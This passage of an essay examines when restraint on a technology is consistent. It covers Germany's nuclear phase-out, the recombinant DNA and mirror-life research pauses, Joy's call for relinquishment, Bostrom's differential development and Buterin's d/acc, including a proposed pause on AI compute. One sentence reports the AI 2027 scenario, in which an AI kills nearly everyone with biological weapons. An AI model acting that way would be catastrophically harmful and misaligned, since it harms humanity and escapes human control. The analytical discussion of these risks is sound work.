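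Supporters of the anti-nuclear movement can also credit it with helping to make solar panels cheaper. The coalition that agreed the original phase-out passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity. German demand for solar panels helped manufacturers cut their costs, which benefited the whole world. This benefit falls outside a study that starts in 2010 and looks only at Germany. It may well be the movement's greatest achievement, but it doesn't justify the closures, because Germany could have subsidised solar panels and kept its reactors running.

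One estimate put the investment needed to extend the reactors' lives at about €500 million each, or €8.5 billion for all seventeen. That is about one to three times the revised annual cost of closing them.

### From unrealistic to harmful

Lovins's first critics mostly thought his ideas were unrealistic. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collected ten replies to his essay, with titles such as "Energy Strategy—A Time for Realism" and "The Road Not Taken—and Wisely So". Others, including the electric utilities, accused him of being anti-progress, and the charge has persisted. In *Remembering the Birth of Conservationism*, a post on a free-market blog, Bradley (2011) associates Lovins with the neo-Malthusians, who expect growing consumption to exhaust the earth's resources.

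As wind and solar power became ordinary industries, it became harder to dismiss their supporters as dreamers. Concern about climate change also gave critics a better argument, because nuclear power produces very little carbon dioxide. They could now accept the environmentalists' aims and argue that closing nuclear plants had worked against those aims. In January 2020 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported the German study under the title *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* and wrote that the closures had "killed thousands of people". World Nuclear News reported the findings to the industry the same month in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. WePlanet makes the same case, and because it is an environmental group, its opponents cannot easily attribute its position to indifference about pollution.

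To answer this charge, campaigners need evidence about what replaced the reactors, and for Germany in the 2010s most of that evidence is against them. Listing technologies they like is not enough, because even sincere support for solar panels does not make the extra coal smoke less harmful.

German voters were slow to turn against the nuclear phase-out. In a 2015 survey, four years after the first closures, 81 per cent supported it. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that a nuclear accident is visible and frightening, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station. Opinion changed when gas became scarce and expensive after the invasion of Ukraine. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent thought the final closures were wrong and 34 per cent thought they were right.

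Several governments have changed course too. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and Italy is preparing to return to nuclear power. In Switzerland, which had ruled out new plants, a 2026 poll found growing acceptance of them, according to SRF's *Atomkraft*.

German opinion on nuclear power has changed more than German policy. The Polish site Money.pl marked the 25th anniversary of the 2001 nuclear phase-out agreement with *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026), "The Germans made a mistake", but its headline also called the decision irreversible. *A Government Admitting a Mistake Is the Hardest Thing in the World* (Welborn, 2026), an American conservative commentary, mocks the German government for regretting the policy while refusing to reverse it. In March 2026 the far-right party AfD proposed restarting reactors, but veterans of the anti-nuclear movement refused to consider it,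 according to *歐洲能源變局* (2026) from the Taiwanese news agency CNA. In November the expert council of R21, a German think tank, also called for a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026).

The restriction has lasted but, contrary to Andreessen's prediction, has not spread to fusion. Another article in CNA's series describes Germany's investment in fusion as an attempt to gain an early lead in a new industry.

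Whether Germany should return to nuclear power is a different question from whether it should have given it up. A study published in 2026 found that old reactors could be running again within four years, but the commentary *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft* replied that this would cost more than it was worth. Opponents can also cite nuclear power's share of global electricity, which has fallen to 8.8 per cent, its lowest in 45 years, according to the nd.DerTag newspaper comment *Die Energiewende ist entschieden* (2026). Nuclear output rose slightly, but demand and renewables are growing much faster. Germany's reactors were cheap to run in 2011 because their owners had already paid for them. Restarting them now would take new money that could go to wind farms, power lines or batteries, so Lovins's argument about competing investments is stronger against a restart than it was against keeping them running.

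## Biologists who paused their own research: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Germany's reactors were supplying electricity when the government closed them, so other sources had to replace it. Biologists, by contrast, have twice tried to stop a line of research in their own field before anyone depended on the results, in 1974 and in 2024.

The earlier case concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They put the joined DNA into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides.

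### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, described an early plan for such an experiment at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. He wanted to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people sat up until midnight arguing about the hazards. Berg later made the molecule but, after colleagues objected, did not put it into bacteria.

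By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to move foreign DNA into bacteria, and many more laboratories could soon do it. Berg then led a committee that included James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily hold off on certain experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists two kinds. One would give bacteria resistance genes of a type they did not already have, which might make an infection untreatable. The other would link genes from animal viruses, some of which could cause cancer, to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass around.

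The committee was more lenient about experiments that linked ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. Scientists could go ahead with them, but the committee said such work should "not be undertaken lightly." All other recombinant DNA research continued, as did the rest of molecular biology.

The pause was meant to last until an international meeting could assess the risks. That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles the participants adopted: scientists should build containment into an experiment's design, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants described four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and recommended using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.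 Most of the paused work could therefore resume under suitable conditions, but the participants still wanted scientists to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed rules for the scientists it paid. It began to relax them in the late 1970s, as the feared infections failed to appear, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. The restrictions shrank in response to evidence, as their authors had said they should, and neither collapsed under pressure nor spread to the rest of biology.

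### Complaints from both sides

Some scientists thought the precautions were unnecessary. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he argued for ending the pause. He later said he regretted signing, because he saw no evidence of danger and thought the rules wasted time and money that should have gone into research. Others feared that voluntary limits would turn into laws that biologists could not easily undo.

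Critics outside the field had the opposite complaint. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that technical questions dominated the meeting and that nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. He says participants made little progress even on the technical rules until lawyers brought up liability.

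The argument became public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at the second-highest level of containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting Harvard for years and was furious to learn of the plan from a newspaper. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its rules, he held a hearing before an overflowing crowd. According to the transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists. *From Controversy to Cure* quotes him asking, "Do scientists ever exercise poor judgment?" He also warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory.

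Some of the opponents were scientists. The councillors questioned a panel that included Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, and Jonathan King of MIT. Science for the People (1976), a group of left-wing scientists, wrote of "potentially disastrous effects" on the health of people living nearby.

Vellucci wanted to stop the research for two years. The council agreed to three months and later added three more, and the City of Cambridge set up a citizens' review board whose members included a doctor, a public health nurse and a former city councillor. The board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Vellucci then asked for 90 more days and got 30. In February 1977 the council rejected his proposal for a complete ban and unanimously adopted the board's rules, with Vellucci voting in favor, according to The Harvard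 Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

The additions were modest. One of them, according to the National Library of Medicine, required the committees overseeing the research to include a representative of laboratory technicians. The citizens had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists after hearing the case against it, and had also considered people the scientists had overlooked. The rules did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

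### What mirror life is and why biologists fear it

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one. For instance, its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and its DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once. Nobody has built one, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in ten to thirty years.

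The fear arises because living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, or might respond too weakly to stop it multiplying. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food outside the laboratory, it might then spread irretrievably through many ecosystems and infect people, animals and plants. These are all predictions, since no mirror bacterium exists.

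Chemists pointed out part of the danger in 1992, but few biologists took it seriously. At a workshop in 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. He recalled that no immunologist was in the room. The foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

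Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was meanwhile studying the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. In 2022 he told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove Esvelt's concerns. It included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared one of the 2019 grants. She ended up convinced, and told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have seen the problem first.

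### What the 2024 warning asked for

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to consider laws against it. They also wanted to stop anyone producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, because either would bring a mirror cell much closer.

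The group also specified what research should continue. Mirror molecules resist being broken down in the body, so they may make longer-lasting drugs, and the group asked for no new restrictions on making them for such purposes. It said most research on synthetic cells should continue too. Studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules could also go on, provided that nobody built a mirror bacterium or its key components. The group asked for regular reviews of the restrictions as science advanced.

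This rule is consistent because it separates things that can reproduce from things that can't, and a drug molecule that leaks from a laboratory can't multiply. Substitution is also unusually easy here, because the main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

Institutions mostly accepted the distinction. In February 2025, a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary produced an "entreaty" that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. An entreaty needed support from only a tenth of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, so this one is weak evidence of what most of them thought. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended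 a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders announced they would not pay for research leading to mirror microbes.

International bodies followed in 2026. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described mirror molecules as "not a focus of concern" and found few likely benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called on governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could build a mirror organism. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wanted the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspected that others were doing so.

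Most of the restraint on mirror-life research is advisory. Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its list of topics open to misuse. Ireland also reported that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. But the scientists who issued the warning don't know of anyone still trying to make mirror bacteria, so the restraint seems to be holding without a law. It has not yet faced a real test, because nobody is able to make mirror bacteria yet.

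Several scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. He later told Ornes that it ranked about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Other sceptics note that some sugars on microbes' surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond current science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research.

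The sharpest practical dispute is over mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version might produce useful drugs much more efficiently than chemical synthesis can. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a ribosome is still far from an organism, and wants to develop it for medicine. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for stopping early enough that nobody with bad intentions could complete the remaining steps, but admits that this may rule out beneficial work.

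Some people have also been suspicious of the motives behind the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that discussion at a June 2026 panel turned to who funds the science and "who funds the alarm". Public agencies had paid for much of the early research, while Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helps fund the organisation that leads work on the risks. This funding is a reason to check the group's arguments carefully, but it hardly explains why Adamala and Glass turned against work they had been excited about.

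### Why few people called them anti-progress

Watson came close to the anti-progress charge when he complained about wasted research, and some biotechnologists fear that restrictions on mirror ribosomes will stifle innovation. But these critics have mostly argued about how great the danger is and how far the rules should extend, and they have had little reason to suggest that Berg or Adamala disliked biology.

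The objectors' standing is the most obvious explanation. Berg, Boyer and Cohen had invented the techniques they asked others to hold off using, and several of the 38 scientists had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, so there was little reason to question their motives. Vellucci had no such record, and he complained at the hearing that "some people think this is all a big joke". But he also wanted a broader and longer ban than the scientists did, and he talked about Frankenstein, so his lack of standing may not have been the reason people laughed. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, opposed recombinant DNA research outright, yet the council voted unanimously to allow it. Critics also call leading AI researchers Luddites for warning about their own field, despite their standing.

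The narrow target probably mattered more. Glass has said that pretty much everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea", but scientists disagree about ribosomes. Those involved have the same standing and fear the same catastrophe in both arguments, but the restrictions would stop different amounts of useful research. In Cambridge, too, a complete ban failed, while rules for particular experiments passed without a dissenting vote.

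An end date seems to help a pause win acceptance but isn't necessary. Berg's committee asked only for a pause until the conference, which took place seven months later. The Cambridge council refused Vellucci a two-year ban but gave him three months, and when he asked for 90 more days it gave him 30. The same man was asking to stop the same research, so the length of the ban was clearly part of what the councillors objected to. The proposed restriction on mirror life, however, has no end date. It would last until someone produces convincing evidence of safety, a burden of proof that critics of the precautionary principle say should never be imposed. Esvelt would be content for it to last indefinitely. Institutions have accepted it anyway, perhaps because its supporters have said what would change their minds and are looking for safe experiments that could do so.

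The hardest explanation to test is that biologists held back because little money was at stake. In 1974 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, and nobody sells mirror bacteria now. But the commercial stakes in recombinant DNA grew quickly. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and by 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. Over the same years, the NIH relaxed its rules, and Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. Commercial pressure may have contributed, but so did growing evidence that the experiments were safe. Because both grew over the same period, their effects are hard to separate.

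Comparing the two episodes therefore rules out an end date as a requirement, since only the 1974 pause had one. It doesn't show which of the other three explanations matters most, because respected scientists made both proposals, both had narrow targets, and neither threatened an established industry. The dispute over ribosomes doesn't fully separate these explanations either, since a wider ban there would also mean losing more potential medicines. Separating them would require a case in which a field's leaders asked to stop one narrow kind of work that was already making a lot of money.

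## Relinquishment and differential technological development

In April 2000, *Wired* published Bill Joy's 20,000-word essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which called for relinquishment, or deliberately giving up a line of research or a technology because it is too dangerous. Joy wanted researchers to give up far more than the biologists did. He worked in a highly profitable industry at the time, as chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped to found, and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language.

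### Joy's argument

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of molecules. An atomic bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, so in practice only governments could build one. Joy thought the new technologies would need little except knowledge, which would put terrible accidents and attacks "within the reach of individuals or small groups". Their products might also copy themselves, so unlike a bomb, an engineered disease or a self-copying machine could keep spreading after its makers lost control of it. He expected the research to be harder to control than earlier weapons work because companies rather than armies were driving most of it.

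Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay and interviewed Joy, quotes his remedy as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy cited the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He thought that verifying relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. He also saw a parallel with the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and wrote that he felt responsible for "the work that I might yet do".

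Joy said he was not a Luddite, and that spring he published an optimistic cover article about computing in *Fortune*. But he admitted seeing some merit in the reasoning of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a campaign against industrial society. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because "change frightens them". Joy's other critics mostly responded to his argument rather than his psychology.

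The weak point of Joy's argument was that his remedy was too broad. His reasons applied to things that can copy themselves outside a laboratory, but he proposed restricting knowledge, and much of the knowledge needed to engineer a plague is also useful for treating disease. He also told Markoff that he doubted anyone could restrain commercial research, so he half expected his own remedy to fail.

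### How much to relinquish

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies were impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy mainly about how much to give up.

Kurzweil thought that abandoning a whole field would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. He also expected it to drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. And he doubted that nanotechnology was a separate field that anyone could abandon, since engineers everywhere were making things smaller for their own reasons. To support this, he quoted a passage by Kaczynski, which argues that modern technology is a single system, so people cannot remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers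 could not be separated, but thought Kaczynski was wrong about which were greater.

If the passage were strictly true, no selective restraint could work, including the kind Kurzweil went on to recommend. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which tiny machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that the server's operators could stop them multiplying. He conceded that this would not work for living things, which carry their own instructions. The biologists who warned about mirror life 24 years later drew almost the same line as the guideline.

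Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits, by his estimate. He thought people would respond even more vigorously to something lethal. But programmers often improved their defences by studying viruses that had already done some damage, and nobody could learn that way from a release that killed nearly everyone.

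Max More, whose *Proactionary Principle* came a few years later, criticized Joy's proposal more harshly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that enforcing it would create a "frightening dystopia". He argued that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though these were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. More still thought Kurzweil's narrower version of relinquishment could reduce some of the dangers. He and Kurzweil both rejected giving up whole fields, but neither treated every restriction as an attack on progress.

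### Brown and Duguid on social brakes

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000) replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology and had left society out of his forecast.

Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In 1940 a physicist predicted that a uranium plant the size of a typewriter would power a car, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed the technology down. Genetically modified crops ran into trouble even faster. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer reply, gave the example of StarLink,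 a modified maize. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated crops.

These examples are less reassuring than they look. Campaigns that critics called anti-progress helped slow nuclear power, but that technology needs uranium and very expensive plants. Joy argued that the next dangerous technologies would need neither. A boycott can ruin a seed company, but it will not stop someone working in secret with cheap equipment.

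Brown and Duguid had a better answer on self-replication. An organism or machine can copy itself only in suitable conditions, and people can change those conditions through sanitation, quarantine or, for a computer virus, disconnecting from the network. They expected artificial replicators to be fragile at first and to depend on carefully controlled surroundings. They acknowledged that some replicators do thrive in new environments, such as a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading off France and California. A mirror bacterium could be much worse because it would have few or no natural enemies.

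They were also confident that robots posed no threat to humanity, partly because computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Computers now converse fluently, so this part of their reply is much less convincing now.

Brown and Duguid did not want people to ignore Joy. They thought it was too weak a response for individual scientists to refuse dangerous work, and they wanted new institutions like those governments had created for nuclear power. They also thought a warning could help prevent the disaster it predicted, but that exaggerating a threat could do harm. For example, Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outrun food helped to justify Britain's harsh Poor Laws.

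### Bostrom's alternative to bans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed these dangers with Joy, but he argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent governments and limited surveillance, so someone could probably evade a ban on any technology that needs no rare materials or large factories.

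How much violations matter depends on the technology. If a few factories illegally make chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the layer can still recover as long as most others comply. But if one laboratory releases a self-replicating machine that can survive in the wild, it may not matter that every other laboratory obeyed the law.

Bostrom therefore wanted people to influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He called this *differential technological development* and defined it as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies." In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

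Bostrom's alternative could still require force in the most extreme cases. In the same paper, he imagined that a laboratory had invented a machine able to build almost anything out of atoms, including replicators that could destroy the biosphere, before anyone had a defence. He wanted countries to restrict its use until defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should be prepared to use force, even if that country had attacked nobody. More had feared that relinquishment would need this kind of enforcement.

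Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly (*Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). He compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition probably stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop. This is a good reply where partial compliance helps, but not for Bostrom's replicator, which has to escape only once.

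### The completion conjecture

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a stronger claim, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". *Differential technological development*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the conjecture in full.

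The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not predict that anyone will build a particular machine, and it has no deadline. In an earlier essay, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) asked people who doubted some future technology whether they thought it impossible or just a long way off, and whether nobody would develop it in fifty, two hundred or ten thousand years. A person can accept the conjecture on a timescale of ten thousand years and still believe that a treaty could hold a technology back for a century.

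People who oppose restrictions often use a similar idea to argue that restraint is futile, because if one country cuts its funding, researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway. Bostrom noticed that scientists almost never make this argument when a government offers them more money, though it would apply equally well. He suspected self-interest, but also saw how the double standard could make sense. Suppose a technology slightly benefits the country that develops it but does greater harm to the world as a whole. If somebody is going to develop it regardless, each country may as well take the benefit. But when every country reasons this way, together they cause the harm that each thinks it cannot prevent.

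Even if all these technologies are coming, Bostrom argued, it still matters when they arrive, who develops them and in what circumstances.

### Why the order of arrival matters

A simple example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2040 and a complete defence against it arrives in 2050, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in each of the ten years between. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of disaster is about 9.6 per cent.

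Suppose people delay the dangerous technology by six years and the defence still arrives in 2050. The unprotected period falls to four years and the risk to about 3.9 per cent. Developing the defence six years sooner would have the same effect. All the figures in this table are invented, and the last column follows from the number of unprotected years.

| | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without defence | Chance of disaster |
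|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 2040 | 2050 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Danger slowed by 6 years | 2046 | 2050 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Defence sped up by 6 years | 2040 | 2044 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Danger slowed by 6 years, defence by 3 | 2046 | 2053 | 7 | 6.8% |
| Both slowed by 6 years | 2046 | 2056 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Both sped up by 6 years | 2034 | 2044 | 10 | 9.6% |

If slowing a dangerous technology delays the defence against it equally, the world is no more likely to avoid disaster. Any disaster would come later, which is worth something to the people alive in the meantime. Equal delay could easily happen, because the same laboratories may be working on both technologies, or researchers may need to study the dangerous one before they can design a defence. So an advocate of delay has to explain what will happen to the defence during the extra years.

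Speeding everything up does not reduce the risk either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in the forum summary, imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. He says the following century would be more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. This is a reply to the view that faster progress in general must make the future safer. The argument would need changing if some other danger, such as nuclear war, threatened people every year until the new technology arrived, because its earlier arrival would then shorten their exposure.

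The example can also illustrate Kurzweil's worry about driving research underground. Suppose slowing the dangerous technology leaves it to less careful people, and the yearly risk rises from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Four unprotected years then carry a total risk of about 9.6 per cent, the same as ten years at the original rate, so the delay does not reduce the total risk.

Slowing a dangerous technology also delays its benefits, whereas speeding up a defence does not. The example leaves out this delay and assumes the defence works perfectly. A defence that stopped only half of disasters would leave a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent for as long as the danger existed.

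### How technologies reduce one another's risks

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) aims to make Bostrom's idea useful to governments and funders. It argues that most efforts at responsible innovation try to shape one technology at a time. It recommends considering groups of technologies together, because one technology can reduce the risks of another.

Work on differential technological development distinguishes between safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less likely to cause harm, as weakened bacteria did for recombinant DNA research. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides a similar benefit at less risk. For example, mirror molecules can be made chemically, without mirror bacteria.

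Sandbrink and colleagues take their main example from climate change. Governments have already changed the relative timing of technologies to reduce a risk, by helping low-emission technologies advance ahead of polluting ones. The example also supports their claim that the approach can help late in the spread of a harmful technology, since people had been burning coal on an industrial scale for some two centuries before solar panels became cheap.

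Proponents of differential technological development say that delaying or halting a technology that increases risk may be beneficial, but only if people can anticipate or identify what technologies will do and can change their relative timing. They find that both are sometimes possible.

The original working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision more cautiously described it as one way to generate options, which people should then judge more broadly. That is sensible, since a policy can reduce one risk and still be a mistake, as closing Germany's reactors probably was.

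### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into something closer to a political programme. In November 2023, about six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, he published *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Nielsen recommends as a broad treatment of the subject. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good and that delay had real costs. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and he wanted to accelerate technologies that favour defence over attack, an approach he called "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but it can also stand for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

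He wanted defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. For disease, he suggested better air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air, and systems that detect outbreaks early. His suggestions for computer security included zero-knowledge proofs, cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. Against misinformation, he liked tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write corrections to posts and publishes those that people with differing views find helpful.

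Decentralisation sets d/acc apart from Bostrom's version. Buterin feared disaster, but also that a government or company would gain enormous power by promising to prevent one. If ordinary people can protect themselves against disease and hacking, they have less need for an authority that watches everyone. Bostrom, by contrast, had included surveillance among the technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it could help enforce regulations.

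Since 2023 Buterin has added ways to slow AI down. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he took seriously the possibility that very powerful AI was only a few years away, in which case building defences might not be enough. He first suggested making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. One version would make owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it, which would give them a reason to secure it.

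If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause" on large-scale computing. Industrial AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from three international bodies, and would stop working without it. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. The authorisation would cover every chip or none, so that no one could use it to switch off a rival. This makes d/acc a clearer case of selective restraint than its name suggests. The proposal is also in some tension with Buterin's distrust of central authority, since three organisations would together control whether most of the world's AI could run.

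In July 2025 Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He objected that *AI 2027* has the attacker's technology advance extremely fast while everyone else's defences stay much as they are now. He thought a world that could cure most diseases would also be much better at detecting and stopping a plague, so the delay between a danger and the defence against it could be shorter than the scenario assumes. Whether he is right depends on people actually installing defences such as air filters.

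### Deciding which technologies are defensive

The proposals of Bostrom, Sandbrink and Buterin all depend on knowing which technologies are dangerous and which protect people. Nielsen argues that telling them apart is often much harder than it looks. He reports that when he discusses examples with well-informed people, many say the answer is obvious, but they disagree about what it is.

Ronald Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles is one of his examples. The Soviet Union relied on being able to hit back if the United States attacked, and a shield would have weakened that threat, even though it sounds purely defensive. An American government that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to strike first, and Soviet leaders who feared this might have done something rash before the shield was ready.

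Weapons kept for retaliation raise the opposite problem. A submarine that can destroy cities after its own country has been hit looks highly offensive, but its purpose is to deter attack. Whether it makes war less likely also depends on who controls it, their military doctrine, and how easily they could use it for a first strike.

Even vaccines can help an attacker, who could immunise one population and then release a disease among another. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and he is probably right. A technology can belong on the list of things to speed up even if it can be misused. Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is harder to classify. Many people see it as a possible protection against global warming. But Bostrom warned in a 2019 paper against forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own, and the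 climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Bostrom's original paper discussed the dangers of superintelligence but still listed it among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He reasoned that if superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help people build defences against self-replicating machines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. He also thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever they did.

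Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would increase the danger from nanotechnology. He suspects that people's lists reflect whatever they are worried about at the time. In 2002, more people were publicly discussing nanotechnology than superintelligence. By 2024 the reverse was true, and he thought few people would still count building superintelligence as a way to reduce risk. Many who share Bostrom's concern about extinction now want to pause the most advanced AI, but Nielsen has come to think it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing defences.

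Two people can both follow the rule "slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones" and reach opposite conclusions about the same technology, because the rule leaves them to decide what is dangerous. The rule alone therefore can't show that it is consistent to restrict superintelligence but not nuclear energy. An honest objector can use it to explain a position, but a dishonest one could just as easily use it to condemn anything they already disliked.

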